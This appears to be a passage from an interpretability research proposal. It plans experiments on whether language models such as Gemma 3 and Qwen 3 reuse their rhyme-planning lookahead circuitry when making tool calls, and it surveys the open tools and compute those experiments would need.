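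The remaining false positive is that the heads carry whatever the model has most recently worked out, whether or not it is a plan. A matched task that asks the model to write the larger answer immediately after the line break can test this too, because the model then needs the number but no lookahead. If the heads carry the number equally well there, they are part of a general route for computed values, and the machinery that verse and tool calls share is not specific to lookahead.

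### Training lookahead on text alone

The strongest evidence would come from giving a model lookahead in verse and finding that it gains lookahead in tool use. Unlike the other experiments, this one doesn't require choosing the right heads or direction beforehand. Gemma-3-12B would be a good model to start with, because it can rhyme but patching its line break has no effect.

Researchers would train one copy of a model on couplets and other text in which an early word depends on a later one, with no code or tool calls. They would train a second copy on the same text using Wu, Morris and Levine's myopic training, so that only the first copy is directly trained to store information for later. Both copies could still learn some of the same planning, since even a myopic model can learn planning that helps it predict the next token.

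Ordinary training on couplets may not teach a model to plan. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing weakens the incentive, and that a model may have more reason to plan when it must continue from its own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning on its own output. Researchers could therefore have the model write whole couplets and reward it for rhyming. The comparison copy would then need a reward that doesn't depend on rhyme, such as one for the right number of words per line.

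Before testing tools, the researchers would check that patching the line break now changes the first copy's rhymes but not the second's. If verse and tool calls share machinery, the first copy should also do better than the second on tool calls that need lookahead, but not on matched calls that don't. Disabling the heads that carry the first copy's new rhyme plan should remove that advantage. The tool tasks should return numbers, so that neither copy benefits from knowing more about rhymes.

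The main risk of a false positive comes from general improvement. Training on verse might teach a model to follow constraints more carefully or pay more attention to line breaks, and either could help with tool calls. The matched tasks would reveal most improvements of this kind. The check on the rhyme heads addresses the rest, because a general improvement should remain without those heads.

Researchers would also need to give both copies the same tool training, save the weights before, after and at regular intervals during it, and repeat the head and patching tests on each checkpoint. If tool training connects calls to existing lookahead, the first copy should learn the tasks sooner, and its rhyme heads should start to affect calls as its accuracy rises. If tool training builds a separate mechanism, the rhyme heads should have no effect on calls even after the model learns to make them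 well.

Testing a model before tool training requires a format it can already write. Wu and colleagues found that the base versions of Gemma named tools poorly even when the prompt supplied the start of the answer, while the base version of Qwen 3 4B wrote calls well. A short Python function call with a few worked examples would be a fairer test of Gemma than the JSON format common in tool use. Wu and colleagues' tool vectors also carried over between base and tuned versions of the same model, keeping most of their accuracy in the middle layers, which is some reason to expect that researchers can compare the same directions across checkpoints.

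### What different results would mean

No single experiment separates all the explanations. The table gives the most likely interpretation of some combinations, assuming that the controls have worked.

| Pattern of results | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The verse probe transfers, but steering does not | Both tasks represent the target, with no sign that the call depends on it |
| The probe and steering transfer, but disabling rhyme heads does no more harm than disabling random heads | Shared word or sound features, with separate routing |
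| Disabling rhyme heads harms planned calls and matched unplanned calls equally | General-purpose heads, not shared planning |
| Disabling rhyme heads harms only planned calls, but the probe does not transfer | A shared route that carries different kinds of target |
| Disabling rhyme heads affects the printing task but not the lookup task | Reuse only for words that the model writes itself |
| Patching in a result changes the call, but not through the rhyme heads | Lookahead to results through a separate route |
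| Patching in a result changes the call through the rhyme heads, and unplanned tasks don't use that route | Shared machinery for planning |
| Verse training improves planned calls, and disabling the rhyme heads removes the gain | Shared machinery that the model can apply to new targets |
| The same interventions have no effect on verse | No test of reuse, because the model has no verse plan at that position or the researchers missed it |

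Shared features with separate routing are the result most likely to mislead researchers. If they ran only the steering experiment, they could report a transfer score of 0.68 and claim that the model reuses its lookahead, when it had only used the same representation of "rain" in both tasks.

A null result is informative only if the same intervention works in verse. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, patching the line break does not change the rhyme, so finding no effect on tool calls would not count against reuse. Researchers should also report the smallest effect they could have detected, as Jacopin did for verse. If an intervention switches none of 100 calls, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

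### Models and tools available now

Gemma-3-27B is the best choice for the first four experiments. Its rhyme heads are known, and it chooses between tools reliably enough to steer. Wu and colleagues switched 78% of its calls to the intended tool, which ties the best result among their models. That effect is large enough to serve as the denominator of a transfer score. They used the instruction-tuned version, so researchers would need to confirm that the rhyme heads have the same function in that version.

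They also need more verse data, because the rates for Ma and Rui's five pairs of prompts ranged from 40% to 90%. The interval around their average is 15 points either side. If it shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, 45 pairs would narrow it to about 5 points either side.

This model has an unusually complete set of open tools. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, along with versions that span several layers, for tracing circuits. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every autoencoder for a pretrained model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the instruction-tuned model. Researchers could use these pairs to compare rhyme features before and after post-training, though post-training includes much more than tool use. Google's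 *gemma scope 2 4b it* model page gives instructions for loading the autoencoders with SAELens, an open software library.

Tracing whole circuits in Gemma 3 should become easier too. Neuronpedia is adding circuit tracing for the new transcoders, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), an interactive demonstration on that website. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a trace can start from any direction in the activations, such as one that a probe has found, and not only from an output token. Researchers could therefore trace back from a direction for "the result will be 2", even though the model never writes that number, and see whether the rhyme heads contribute to that direction.

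Qwen-3 is the most practical alternative. Hanna and Ameisen have published their code and transcoders for models up to 14B. They report that their experiments need at least 40 GB of GPU memory and take about a day on one Nvidia H200, and they recommend 3 TB of disk space. Because Qwen-3 looks up most rhymes late in the line, it would be better to compare tool calls with the choice of "a" or "an", where the 14B model does plan. That would test whether tool calls reuse the model's lookahead on text, but not whether they reuse the verse mechanism.

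Researchers can develop the methods with less compute. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists open transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Jacopin ran all his experiments on one consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Small models work for debugging the patching code and checking that the tool tasks work, but testing for reuse requires a model that plans its rhymes.
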